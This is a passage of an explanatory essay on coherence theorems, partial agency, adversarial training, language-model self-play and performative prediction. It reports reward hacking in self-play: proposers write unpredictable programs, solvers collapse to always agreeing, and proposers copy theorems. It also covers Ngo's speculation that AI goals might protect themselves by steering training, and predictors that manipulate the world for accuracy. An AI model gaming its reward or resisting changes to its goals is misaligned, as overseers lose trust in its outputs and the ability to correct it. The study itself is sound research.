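The best known is by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
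- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that might yield X to the same gamble with Y in X's place.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in its preferences, some gambles on X and Z are better than Y and others are worse.

Dominated strategies don't appear in the theorem. Dutch book arguments do show how bets can guarantee an agent a loss, but they constrain the agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies and comes closest to supporting the argument, but it assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

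The money pump arguments have assumptions of their own. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money pump for each of the four axioms. Thornley concentrates on completeness because, he notes, the pumps for the other three axioms all assume it.

Thornley gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might not prefer either one to the other. Adding a dollar to the egg probably wouldn't make her prefer it, as it would if she were indifferent. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with complete preferences has none.

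A gap in her preferences seems to expose her to a money pump, a series of swaps that leaves her worse off. She has the egg with the dollar and swaps it for the album, since she has no preference between them. She then swaps the album for the egg without the dollar, for the same reason, and is a dollar down. Thornley answers that she can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She turned down the egg with the dollar, so she won't accept the egg without it. The rule never makes her act against a preference, because she had no preference about the last swap.

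*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up to Thornley's post, states the disputed claim as saying that any strategy that doesn't maximise utility could be made strictly better, and argues that this is false in general. Some readers had objected to the original post's title because the theorems are real and do concern a kind of coherence. That objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the first step is correct.

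This helps the max-min agent less than one might hope. The switch agent gets into trouble in a loop where it has a definite preference, rather than a gap, at each step. These preferences form a cycle, whereas Thornley's proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive.

His rule cuts the loop short. The agent begins at (up, up) and flips twice to reach (down, down). The rule forbids the next flip because it would lead to (down, up), which the agent ranks below the (up, up) it started with. The agent stops with the switches matching, as they were at the start, and two cents poorer. The rule has halved the cost of the first lap and prevented any others, but it has also made the agent act against its preference for the third flip. The agent that looked ahead did better because it never made the first flip.

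All this assumes that the agent cares about positions. If it cares about the sequence of flips, as an agent with an objective over whole histories does, it may have paid a cent each for exactly the four flips it wanted. Anyone who uses a money pump to predict an agent's behaviour first has to establish what its preferences are about.

There may still be some pressure toward consistency, because, as Demski observed, a system able to modify itself will often make itself more consistent. On day 0, for example, the impatient saver locks her money away until day 11. The max-min agent could do something similar by welding one switch in place while it is working the other. It would then be consistent in a sense, but whether it pursued f alone or −f alone would depend on which switch it welded first.

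### Bags of agents

Demski asked in *Partial Agency* whether partial agents are "really bags of full agents keeping each other down". He thought this was a little true. Game theorists use the term "price of anarchy" for what a group loses when its members each pursue their own payoff. In the symmetric equilibrium of chicken, each driver loses 0.1, but would lose nothing if both always swerved. The consultant, a single person, loses 4 points per report in much the same way.

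He still didn't find this the most useful way to think about partial agents, because it treats full agents as the basic ingredient, which he thought was backwards. Partial agency of the belief-forming kind seemed to him fundamental to full agency, since an agent has to fit its beliefs to the world before it can do much to change the world. Explaining partial agents as collections of full agents would then lead to an infinite regress, because each of those full agents would itself need partial agents as parts.

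Another of his worries was that agents in a bag can make deals. The consultant's two decisions would quickly agree to write both sets of notes, and then she would no longer be myopic. Demski therefore wanted to rule out bargaining between decisions, even though he was using game theory to describe them. He preferred to think of a single policy that makes the trade-offs its weights call for. (He was happier to think of the hypotheses inside a learning system as competitors, but noted that these may be partial agents themselves.)

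Deals are also a good way to tell whether an agent really contains other agents. Two people who controlled the switches and paid a cent per flip would eventually agree to settle the matter with a coin toss and stop flipping. A machine that merely adjusts one variable up the slope of f and another down it will keep paying forever, because no part of it can make or keep an agreement. The description "two players with payoffs f and −f" fits both cases, so the difference shows only when there is something to negotiate.

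The case for subagents is therefore strongest where we see something like negotiation, as when people keep promises they made when they were younger and wanted other things. A committee whose members must all approve any change will have preferential gaps. If one member wants the egg and another the album, adding a dollar to the egg won't change the second member's mind. The committee's preferences are incomplete even if each member's are complete, and it can still be sensible.

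Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* develops this idea into a sketch of how an agent's goals might change over time. Ngo, an AI researcher, had argued earlier that as systems became more intelligent, they would merge their goals into simpler ones until they cared about only one thing. Here he considers why that might not happen. Agents have reason to protect their goals, because a future self with different goals won't pursue the current ones. But goals can't stay entirely fixed. For example, a medieval believer whose chief aim is to get his soul into heaven has to revise or abandon that aim if he stops believing in souls.

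Ngo's model of how an agent balances these pressures has three assumptions. First, the agent's goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and look after themselves. Second, the agent has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, which bargains with the rest. Third, outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, though they affect each goal's bargaining power and how easily the goals can make binding agreements. Under these assumptions, an unsophisticated goal that secured influence early can keep it long after more sophisticated goals arrive. An agent with only one goal is the limiting case in which the systematising goal has overwhelming bargaining power.

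He draws on work by Scott Garrabrant, who had argued that the outcome of a bargain needn't satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The switches show how this can happen. Suppose Left and Right form a coalition and choose whatever maximises the product of their average payoffs, a standard rule for dividing the gains from a bargain. To keep the payoffs positive, let Left get f and Right get 1 − f. The coalition's score is

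E[f] × (1 − E[f])

Matching switches score 1 × 0 = 0, and differing switches also score 0. Tossing a fair coin to choose between these outcomes scores 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the coalition prefers the toss to either outcome. This preference violates the independence axiom, and no maximiser of expected utility can have it, because the average of two equal scores is the same score. The coalition still has a clear standard for choosing, and it reaches the same average of 1/2 as von Neumann's players without anyone having to hide a coin toss.

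Ngo describes his proposal as speculative and vague, and he raises objections to each assumption. One assumption is that the goals inside an AI system understand their own situation. This is bolder than assuming that the system itself does, which researchers still debate. He finds the assumption plausible for something as broad as a worldview and less so for smaller parts. A neural network may also be unable to influence how training changes it, although he expects capable systems to find ways to do so, for example by choosing their own training data.

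Agreements between past and future selves are the weakest point, because nobody enforces them. A later self will often be wiser, and under great pressure to drop a foolish promise. Ngo replies that someone who breaks promises to her past self can hardly expect her future self to keep hers. He presents this as a reason to look for a stable habit of keeping such promises, but doesn't claim to have shown that one exists. One commenter objected that he hadn't said what a goal is. Without an account of goals, we can't tell whether a channel with a weight of −1 is a member of the coalition or only a term with a negative sign.

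The solo chess player looks more like a case of the minus sign. If White and Black were members of a coalition who both valued her evening, they would agree a draw on the first move. She plays on because she enjoys the game or wants the practice, and she gets neither unless she tries to win with both colours. Over the whole evening, she may be one coherent agent who works against herself in the game because that is the best way to get what she wants.

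## Which learning systems push one quantity in opposite directions?

Engineers sometimes build max-min systems on purpose, training one part to raise a quantity and another to lower it, because what the parts learn by competing is useful for something else.

### Reversing the gradient

Suppose we have thousands of labelled pictures of handwritten digits on plain backgrounds. We want a neural network to read digits on busy, coloured backgrounds, but our pictures of those have no labels. A network trained only on the plain pictures will do badly on the coloured ones, because it will rely on details that only the plain ones have.

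*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) proposed a network with three parts. A feature extractor turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features. A label predictor uses the features to name the digit, and a domain classifier uses the same features to guess which of the two collections the picture came from.

Training adjusts the domain classifier to lower its error and the feature extractor to raise that same error. If a well-trained classifier still can't tell the collections apart, the features contain little information about the background, and a label predictor trained on plain pictures is more likely to work on coloured ones. The feature extractor must also keep the digit error low, because otherwise it could raise the domain classifier's error by giving every picture the same features.

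Write L_y for the digit error and L_d for the domain classifier's error. Each adjustable number θ in the feature extractor then changes by

change in θ = −(step size) × (∂L_y/∂θ − λ × ∂L_d/∂θ)

where λ sets the strength of the opposition. Suppose a small increase in θ would lower L_y at a rate of 3 and L_d at a rate of 2. Training that lowered both errors would increase θ at a speed of 5. With λ = 0, which is a stop-gradient, the speed is 3. With λ = 1 it is only 1, because the help that θ gives the domain classifier now counts against the change.

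Neural-network software normally lowers a single error. It runs a picture forward through the layers, computes the error, and then works backward, multiplying slopes layer by layer to find out how each parameter affected the result. Ganin and Lempitsky got this software to make opposed updates by inserting one extra layer, the gradient reversal layer, between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. On the way forward, the layer passes its input on unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the slope by −λ. As equations, these two rules are

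R(x) = x and dR/dx = −λ

A function that returns its input has a slope of 1, so no function satisfies both equations when λ is positive. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore called the layer a "pseudo-function". The domain classifier's error depends on both the features and the classifier, so the opposed updates are generally not the gradient of any single function. Software designed to minimise a function can carry out these updates only if someone gives it a false slope.

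Ganin and Lempitsky tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made a second collection, MNIST-M, by blending the digits with patches of colour photographs. People can still read the blended digits easily.

| Training | Accuracy on MNIST-M |
|---|---|
| Labelled MNIST only | 57.5% |
| Subspace alignment, an earlier adaptation method | 60.8% |
| Gradient reversal | 81.5% |
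| MNIST-M with its labels | 98.9% |

Gradient reversal closed 58% of the accuracy gap between a network with no adaptation and one trained with the missing labels. It also raised accuracy from 59.2% to 71.1% when a network trained on photographs of house numbers had to read MNIST digits. It failed when a network trained on MNIST had to read house numbers. The researchers think this is probably because MNIST is less varied, so a network that has seen only MNIST produces very different features for house numbers than for MNIST digits.

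Fooling the domain classifier doesn't guarantee correct labels either. If coloured 3s had the features of plain 8s, and coloured 8s those of plain 3s, the domain classifier could be just as unable to tell coloured digits from plain ones while the label predictor got every coloured 3 and 8 wrong.

Later researchers used the gradient reversal layer to train other networks with opposing objectives. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) trains classifiers to increase their disagreement with each other and a feature extractor to reduce it. Its main method uses three separate training steps, but a version with the layer needed only one and performed about as well.

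### Generators and discriminators

Ganin and Lempitsky noted that their method resembled generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN has two networks. The generator turns random noise into artificial data, such as pictures, and the discriminator estimates the probability D that a given item is real. They contest the quantity

V = average of log D(real item) + average of log(1 − D(generated item))

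Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V by giving real items a D near 1 and generated items a D near 0. It adjusts the generator to lower V. The generator can affect only the second term, which it lowers by producing items that the discriminator rates as probably real.

Suppose the real data are tosses of a fair coin and the generator produces heads every time. Tails can only come from the real data, so the best discriminator sets D(tails) = 1. In an equal mixture of real and generated tosses, one head in three is real, so it sets D(heads) = 1/3. This gives V ≈ −0.95. If the generator instead produces heads half the time, the best discriminator sets D = 1/2 for both outcomes, and V = 2 log(1/2) ≈ −1.39, the lowest value any generator can reach against the best discriminator.

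The same is true of data of any kind. *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge* (2022) restates a theorem, proved by Goodfellow and colleagues, that lowering V against the best discriminator amounts to reducing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated data. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same. At the minimax equilibrium, the generator therefore reproduces the real distribution and the discriminator outputs one half for every input.

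In practice, engineers often train the generator to maximise log D instead of minimising log(1 − D). Early in training, the discriminator rejects nearly every generated item, so D might be 0.01. A small rise in the score from which it computes D then lowers log(1 − D) at a rate of 0.01, but raises log D at a rate of 0.99. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) reports that training works better when the generator maximises log D. The two networks still push D in opposite directions on generated items, but their payoffs no longer add up to zero. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) says the minimax version is of interest mostly because it is easy to analyse.

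The equilibrium proof also assumes that the generator can produce any distribution and the discriminator can be any function. In practice both are neural networks, and V has many separate peaks and valleys as their parameters vary. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the classical minimax and convergence results don't hold in this setting. It lists the usual remedies, such as updating the discriminator several times for each generator update, and describes them as practical methods that don't solve the game exactly. Since the early 2020s, most leading image generators have been diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and don't need a discriminator.

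### Language models that set their own problems

Researchers have since returned to contests of this kind to train language models. A model needs many suitable problems to practise on, and people can write only a limited number. In self-play, a proposer writes the problems and a solver answers them.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both a solver and a "Challenger" that writes instructions for the solver to answer. A special prompt switches the model into the Challenger role. A separate reward model scores each answer. The solver's reward is this score, and the Challenger's is minus the average score of the answers to its instruction, so training pushes the solver to raise the score and the Challenger to lower it.

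Suppose the Challenger writes two instructions whose answers score 6 and 2 points on average. The overall average is 4, so training makes instructions like the first less likely and instructions like the second more likely. An answer to the second instruction that scores 3 is one point above that instruction's average, so training makes such answers more likely too. The program adds the two updates and applies them to the same parameters. Because the model has billions of parameters, its training can go round in loops, whereas training a model with only one parameter would always follow some objective.

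The Challenger's instructions got harder. After 500 rounds it generated a question about Montessori classrooms, and after 1,500 it generated a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. A penalty for straying too far from the original model discouraged meaningless instructions, but in some experiments the game still degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver began answering most questions in Python, even when that was plainly unhelpful.

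Kuba and colleagues then had the original model rate the quality of each exchange out of 7, and added this rating to both roles' rewards. Both roles are now rewarded for quality while still competing over the original score, so the game is no longer zero-sum. They found that with this change they could continue training more or less indefinitely.

The researchers compared the trained models with the original, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on everyday instructions. The original wins a third of the time against itself, because wins, ties and losses are equally likely. Against the original, the exactly opposed version won 40.1% of the time, the version with the quality rating 40.6%, and a model trained on Alpaca, an existing instruction dataset, 40.9%. When they continued training from the Alpaca model, the quality version rose to 43.1%, but the exactly opposed version fell to 40.0%. So self-play almost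 matched training on ordinary data, and it improved on that training only when the two roles had a common interest.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, also used one model in both roles, but they had it set programming problems, which a computer can check. In one type of problem, the proposer writes a program and an input, Python runs them, and the solver has to predict the output. The solver gets 1 for a correct answer. The proposer gets 1 minus the solver's success rate, except that it gets 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. (Both also lose points for badly formatted responses.)

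With eight attempts per problem, the proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a problem solved once, 0.5 for one solved four times, and 0 for one never solved. The proposer's and solver's rewards are therefore opposed only among problems solved at least once, and neither role gains from an impossible problem.

Their best model with 7 billion parameters improved from 40.2% to 50.4% on a combined average of coding and mathematics tests. The strongest competing model of the same size, trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6%, although it started from a different variant of the base model.

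### Rewarding difficulty alone

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) rewarded the proposer with 1 minus the solver's success rate, even when a problem was impossible. They tested this with and without a filter that passed a program to the solver only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

Without the filter, the proposer started proposing programs whose output depends on random ordering, on how the computer displays decimals, or on side effects. Nobody can reliably predict such output, so these programs earn the proposer a high reward and the solver can learn nothing from them. The solver could predict about 14% of outputs before training. Training with the filter raised this to 71%, while training without the filter lowered it to 0.2%.

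Pu and colleagues also tried rewarding the solver for consistent answers instead of correct ones. The solver gave 16 answers to each problem, and the reward for each answer was the fraction of the 16 that matched it.

| Standard for the proposer's difficulty reward | Solver's reward | Accuracy with filter | Accuracy without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| True output | Correct answers | 71% | 0.2% |
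| True output | Agreement with itself | 67% | 0.2% |
| Output claimed by the proposer | Agreement with itself | 67% | 0.7% |

A solver that always gives the same answer gets the highest possible score for agreement. Without the filter, the solver reached this state within about 200 training steps, with nearly perfect agreement and almost no correct answers. It did so sooner when the proposer's reward used the true output. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the cleaner programs that such a proposer writes, which make it easier for the solver to agree on a wrong answer.

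They repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which every program has one definite output. There, a solver rewarded for correct answers stayed near its starting accuracy even without the filter, while one rewarded for agreement still collapsed. The first kind of collapse therefore comes from ambiguous problems, and the second from the solver's reward.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the choice of reward. Their experiments don't directly test the *Absolute Zero* rule, which gives the proposer no reward for problems that the solver always fails, but that rule would offer only partial protection. If a program lists two names in an order that changes from run to run, the solver will be right about half the time, and the proposer could keep earning a reward of 0.5 for it forever. *Absolute Zero* also runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs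 differ, but this program would pass that check about half the time.

### Less opposed successors

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) updates a single model first as proposer and then as solver, and keeps only problems that the solver gets right sometimes but not always. Other systems use separate copies of a model for the two roles. *SPADE* (2026) reports that separate copies did better than shared parameters in two earlier projects, R-Zero and Tool-R0, although R-Zero stopped improving after a few rounds.

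*CompassPlay* (2026) largely drops the opposition. Its proposer earns a reward for problems that would teach the solver something useful, because two equally hard problems can teach it very different things. For each problem, the program compares the direction in which a training step would move the solver's parameters with the direction that would improve the solver's answers to a fixed set of reference problems. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if opposite. The proposer still gets no such reward for problems that the solver always or never gets right.

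One of the experiments trained only the solver, which helps show how much the contest contributes. All the experiments started from the same model and used programming problems for practice.

| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solver only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Solver, and proposer rewarded for difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Solver, and proposer rewarded for useful problems | 58.4% | 50.4% |

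Most of the improvement came from practice at solving. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty added 1.9 points in coding and nothing in mathematics. The solver-only figures come from a single run, and the mathematics results for *CompassPlay* varied by several points across its three runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

A proposer that cooperates with the solver can also exploit its reward. In a second experiment, on mathematical proofs, the proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that proof supplied the reference direction. The proposer learned to return the same theorem with little changed except the names. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible problems were near-copies, compared with less than 1% under a difficulty reward. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

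### Descending and rotating

These contests can collapse through bad problems, but they can also fail because of how the two sides move as they learn, even when the problems or pictures are fine. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) splits this motion into a part that goes downhill and a part that rotates.

In one of their examples, one player controls x and lowers x²/2 + 10xy, while the other controls y and lowers y²/2 − 10xy. Their combined motion is

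dx/dt = −x − 10y and dy/dt = −y + 10x

This is the max-min agent's inward spiral with c = 10, but rotating in the opposite direction. The terms −x and −y descend the function (x² + y²)/2, and the terms with 10 produce the rotation. In general, Balduzzi and colleagues separate descent from rotation by splitting the matrix of second derivatives into its symmetric and antisymmetric parts, as Letcher and colleagues do.

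The rotation limits how large a step the players can take. With a step size of s, each step multiplies their squared distance from the origin by

(1 − s)² + (10s)²

For s = 0.01 this is about 0.99, so they approach the origin slowly. For s = 0.032 it is 1.04 and they drift away, and for s = 0.1 it is 1.81 and they move away quickly. Without the rotation, any step size below 2 would bring them to the origin.

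GANs show a similar problem. Balduzzi and colleagues trained one to reproduce points from 16 clusters arranged in a square grid. With ordinary training, the generator covered only some of the clusters, then hopped from one set to another, which they compare to circling. When they added a correction computed from the antisymmetric part, the generator learned all 16.

On f = xy, where the max-min agent moves in the direction (y, −x) and circles, their correction adds a multiple of (−x, −y), which points straight at the origin. An older method, extragradient, achieves something similar without second derivatives. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games* (2021) traces it to Korpelevich in 1976. Starting from x = 1, y = 0 with a step size of 0.5, it works like this:

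1. Take an ordinary step as a trial. The direction at (1, 0) is (0, −1), so the trial ends at (1, −0.5).
2. Find the direction at the trial point, which is (−0.5, −1).
3. Return to (1, 0) and take the real step in this new direction, which leads to (0.75, −0.5).

The ordinary step would increase the squared distance from the origin from 1 to 1.25, whereas the extragradient step reduces it to 0.8125. According to *Exploring New Frontiers in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), the direction at the trial point has already turned partly inward, so following it moves the agent closer to the origin.

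For any step size s, an ordinary step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + s², and an extragradient step multiplies it by 1 − s² + s⁴. The second factor is below 1 for every s between 0 and 1. With s = 0.5, the distances are as follows.

| Steps | Ordinary steps | Extragradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 3.05 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 9.31 | 0.13 |

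*A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that the agent must compute its gradients twice per step, which doubles the computation.

Corrections like these can also lead players to a bad outcome. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which two players both want to get as far from the origin as possible. Consensus optimisation, an existing method that favours points where the slopes are small, can bring them to the origin and leave them there, at the worst point for both. Balduzzi and colleagues' own correction can fail similarly if its sign is fixed, so they developed a test for choosing the sign.

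### What the designer wants

On f = xy, extragradient brings the agent to the origin, where f is 0. One channel could have pushed f towards large positive values and the other towards large negative ones, but the designer usually doesn't mind what value f takes. Balduzzi and colleagues say they want stable fixed points because these yield pleasing samples in GANs, and they are not concerned with the players' losses as such. Their correction may make a player increase its own loss, which they accept if it helps the system settle.

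A low value of V would be a poor goal for a GAN, because a faulty discriminator can produce one even when the generator outputs pure noise. If the discriminator assigns every input a 99% probability of being real, then V = log 0.99 + log 0.01, or about −4.6, which is far below the equilibrium value of −1.39. A V of −1.39 indicates a good generator only if the discriminator has raised V as far as it can.

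A high error for Ganin and Lempitsky's domain classifier can mislead in the same way. If the classifier got every picture wrong, reversing its answers would separate the two collections perfectly, so the features would still contain everything that training was supposed to remove. The designer needs features from which even a good classifier can do no better than chance. After training, the feature extractor and the label predictor read digits, and the domain classifier is no longer needed.

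## Why should a predictor change its forecast and not the world?

A forecaster can make a forecast accurate by changing it to match the world or by changing the world to match it. Someone who predicts eclipses can only do the first, but a banking regulator who says on television that a bank will fail can do both, because depositors who hear him will take out their money.

*Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (Mayli M., 2021) describes an unconscious patient called Chris whose brain tests point to a poor outcome. Because of this prognosis, his doctors withdraw life support, and he dies. The prognosis comes true, but it would have done so even if he could have recovered with more treatment. If the hospital treats every such patient this way, the test will look perfect in its records, whether or not the test is any good.

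People want forecasts so that they can decide what to do, but a measure of accuracy gives the same credit for changing the world to fit the forecast as for changing the forecast to fit the world. If a forecaster earns a good score by changing the world, the score no longer shows that she knew anything, and she has pushed the world towards whatever was easiest to predict. *Partial Agency* accepts that a learner that never manipulates its data gives up some accuracy, and Demski thinks that is exactly what we want.

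A forecast can do good by influencing what it predicts. Jonah told the people of Nineveh that God would destroy their city, so they repented and the city survived. His forecast was wrong because it worked as a warning, and a prophet rewarded for accuracy would have had a reason not to give it.

### The Predict-O-Matic

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (Demski, 2019) presents the problem as a story. A company builds a machine that answers questions by making predictions, and the staff argue about what will happen once people act on its answers. An intern points out that some questions have several answers that would each come true if the machine gave them, so the machine will have to choose among them. A mathematician replies that the machine's learning rule only moves each answer toward what it should have been, given what happened, and doesn't plan for a good score. Such a rule may never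 find a self-fulfilling answer, and the machine's answers could cycle or wander forever.

An economist in the story compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders earn money by improving on the current forecast. Suppose the market gives a factory a 10% chance of burning down, and pays a trader the amount by which she reduces the squared error. She raises the forecast to 100% and secretly sets fire to the factory. The squared error falls from 0.81 to 0, so she collects 0.81. If the market had already said 90%, the same fire would have earned her only 0.01. She earns the most by causing events the market considers unlikely, so the engineer concludes that the machine might maximise prediction error.

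The arsonist resembles a max-min agent, since she lowers the error through her forecast and raises it by acting on the world. But Demski later noticed that the argument proves less than the engineer thought, because the arsonist only wants the market's existing forecast to be bad. If every possible forecast were bad, she couldn't profit by correcting the market. So she has a reason to surprise the other traders, but no reason to make the world random. Demski also said that he didn't confidently endorse any of his characters' views, and that he partly meant the ending to show that none of them was right.

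### One announcement, two pulls

Suppose a newspaper announces the probability p that each week's concert will sell out. When the forecast is high, readers hurry to buy tickets, so concerts sell out with frequency

q = 0.2 + 0.6p

The newspaper pays its forecaster by the Brier score, which is minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a sell-out as 1 and anything else as 0. On average this comes to

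S(p, q) = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The first term is a penalty for being wrong. The second is a penalty for unpredictable concerts, which is largest when q is 50% and disappears when the outcome is certain. If the forecaster can't affect q, he can't change the second term, so his best forecast is p = q. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if an honest forecast is always the unique best one for a forecaster with no influence.

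A forecaster who treats the frequency as fixed keeps adjusting his forecast to match the latest record. If he starts by announcing 90%, concerts sell out 74% of the time, so he announces 74%. Then they sell out 64.4% of the time, then 58.6%, and so on down to 50%. He stops there because a forecast of 50% produces a frequency of 50%.

A forecaster who uses both channels looks at how the score depends on p once the readers have responded. Substituting for q gives

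S = −0.2 − 0.2p(1 − p)

| Forecast | Actual frequency | Penalty for being wrong | Penalty for unpredictability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | −0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | −0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.20 |

He announces 0% or 100% and is wrong by 20 points either way. The only honest forecast, 50%, has the lowest score of all.

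We can see the two channels at work by starting at p = 0.6, where concerts sell out 56% of the time. The slope of the score has two parts:

through the forecast: −2(p − q) = −2 × 0.04 = −0.08

through the world: (2p − 1) × 0.6 = 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.12

The first part is negative because the forecast is slightly too high. The second is positive because a higher forecast brings more sell-outs, and anyone who has forecast more than 50% gains from them. The two parts add up to +0.04, so a forecaster who counts both keeps raising his forecast until it reaches 100%. One who ignores the second part lowers his forecast to 50%.

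If the world channel has weight w, the slope is (1.2w − 0.8)(p − 0.5). The forecaster moves away from 50% if w is above 2/3 and toward it if w is below 2/3. Even with w = −1 he settles at 50%, because 50% is both the honest forecast and the one that makes concerts hardest to predict. As in the game of chicken with identical drivers, one number controls both channels, so each of these forecasters has some objective. With w = 0 he maximises −0.4(p − 0.5)², which is different from what the newspaper pays him for.

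The honest forecast scores worst only because the readers respond so strongly. If the frequency were 0.35 + 0.3p, the honest forecast would still be 50%, but it would earn the best score. It would do so only because it is exactly 50%. For a more popular band, the frequency might be 0.49 + 0.3p. The honest forecast is then 70%, with a score of −0.21. The forecaster can raise the score to −0.201 by announcing 85%, after which 74.5% of the concerts sell out.

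### Stable and optimal forecasts

Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it can influence what it predicts. Let r(p) be the frequency that results from announcing p. Their theory covers machine-learning models of many kinds, but for a single forecast its two main definitions are

performatively stable: p* = the p that maximises S(p, r(p*))

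performatively optimal: p° = the p that maximises S(p, r(p))

The stable forecast is the best one for the world it brings about, if that world is held fixed. The optimal forecast also accounts for how the world would change if the forecast changed. For the concerts, 50% is stable, and 0% and 100% are both optimal.

The first definition has the same form as the Nash equilibrium condition in chicken. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes the corresponding game, in which one player chooses p to get the best score against q, and the other chooses q to match r(p). At an equilibrium, the forecast is stable. If the player choosing p instead moves first, knowing that the other will then match q to r(p), she chooses an optimal forecast.

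With a strictly proper scoring rule, every stable forecast p* is a fixed point, meaning that it equals r(p*), the probabilities that result from making it. If those probabilities are held fixed, the best report is r(p*), so p* can be the best report only if the two are equal. Treutlein and Hudson also show that every fixed point is stable, so the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

Optimal forecasts are almost never honest. Treutlein and Hudson (2022), in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, find the condition by setting the two pulls equal and opposite. Under the Brier score, an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 must satisfy

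p − r(p) = r′(p) × (p − 1/2)

where r′(p) is how fast the frequency rises with the forecast. The left side is the forecaster's error. For the popular band it is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, which is the gap between 85% and 74.5%. The error can be zero only if the audience doesn't respond to small changes in the forecast, or if the forecast happens to be 50%. Other smooth scoring rules have a similar condition. The post proves that if we draw the audience's response at random from a broad class of smooth responses, the probability that an optimal forecast between 0 and 1 is also honest is zero.

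Betting offers a more familiar example. Suppose a gambler buys tickets that each pay $1 if the concert sells out. He believes the chance is 70%, so he buys every ticket that costs up to 70 cents. He may then buy another at 72 cents, at a small loss, if doing so would make readers more confident and a sell-out more likely, because the tickets he already owns would gain value. A commenter on the post suggested that this could explain why people are so often overconfident, since if confidence helps you succeed, it pays to have more of it than the facts justify.

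### The price of honest forecasts

The Brier score limits how wrong an optimal forecast can be. If raising the forecast by one percentage point never moves the frequency by more than L points, the error is at most L/2. For the concerts, L is 0.6, so the limit is 0.3, or 30 percentage points, and the actual error is 20. Paying the forecaster by the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, would lower the limit to about 0.22L.

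For events that either happen or don't, other scoring rules can make the error as small as we like. Under the rule in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the penalty for a small misreport grows with the forecast p in proportion to e^(Kp), where K is L divided by the error we will accept. To keep the concert forecaster within one point of the truth, K has to be 60. The penalty for the same small misreport is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as large near a forecast of two-thirds as near one-half, so he would have hardly any reason to study concerts with forecasts near one-half compared with those near two-thirds.

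*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that any scoring rule with such a guarantee must have stakes that vary exponentially from one probability to another. It also proves that with three possible outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every audience whose response stays within a given limit. When the influence is weak, the error we have to tolerate is at least proportional to it.

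Noticeable errors were common in a simulation of 948 random audiences responding to Brier-score forecasts of five possible outcomes. The optimal forecast was 0.10 from the truth on average, about the distance produced by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. But these audiences were random matrices, so we can infer little from this figure about how real depositors or concert-goers would behave.

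Dividing the influence among many people works better. Treutlein and Hudson consider a market that scores each trader separately and whose forecast is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts. A trader with 1% of the weight has 1% of the influence, so in the concert example the Brier score would give her an incentive to misreport by at most 0.3 percentage points. If all the traders are small, the market's forecast is close to a fixed point. This result assumes that traders affect the world only through the market's forecast, so it gives no protection from the arsonist.

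### When several forecasts would come true

Ignoring the world channel makes the forecaster honest, but sometimes more than one honest forecast is available. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. After a forecast of p, the probability of a run is

r(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

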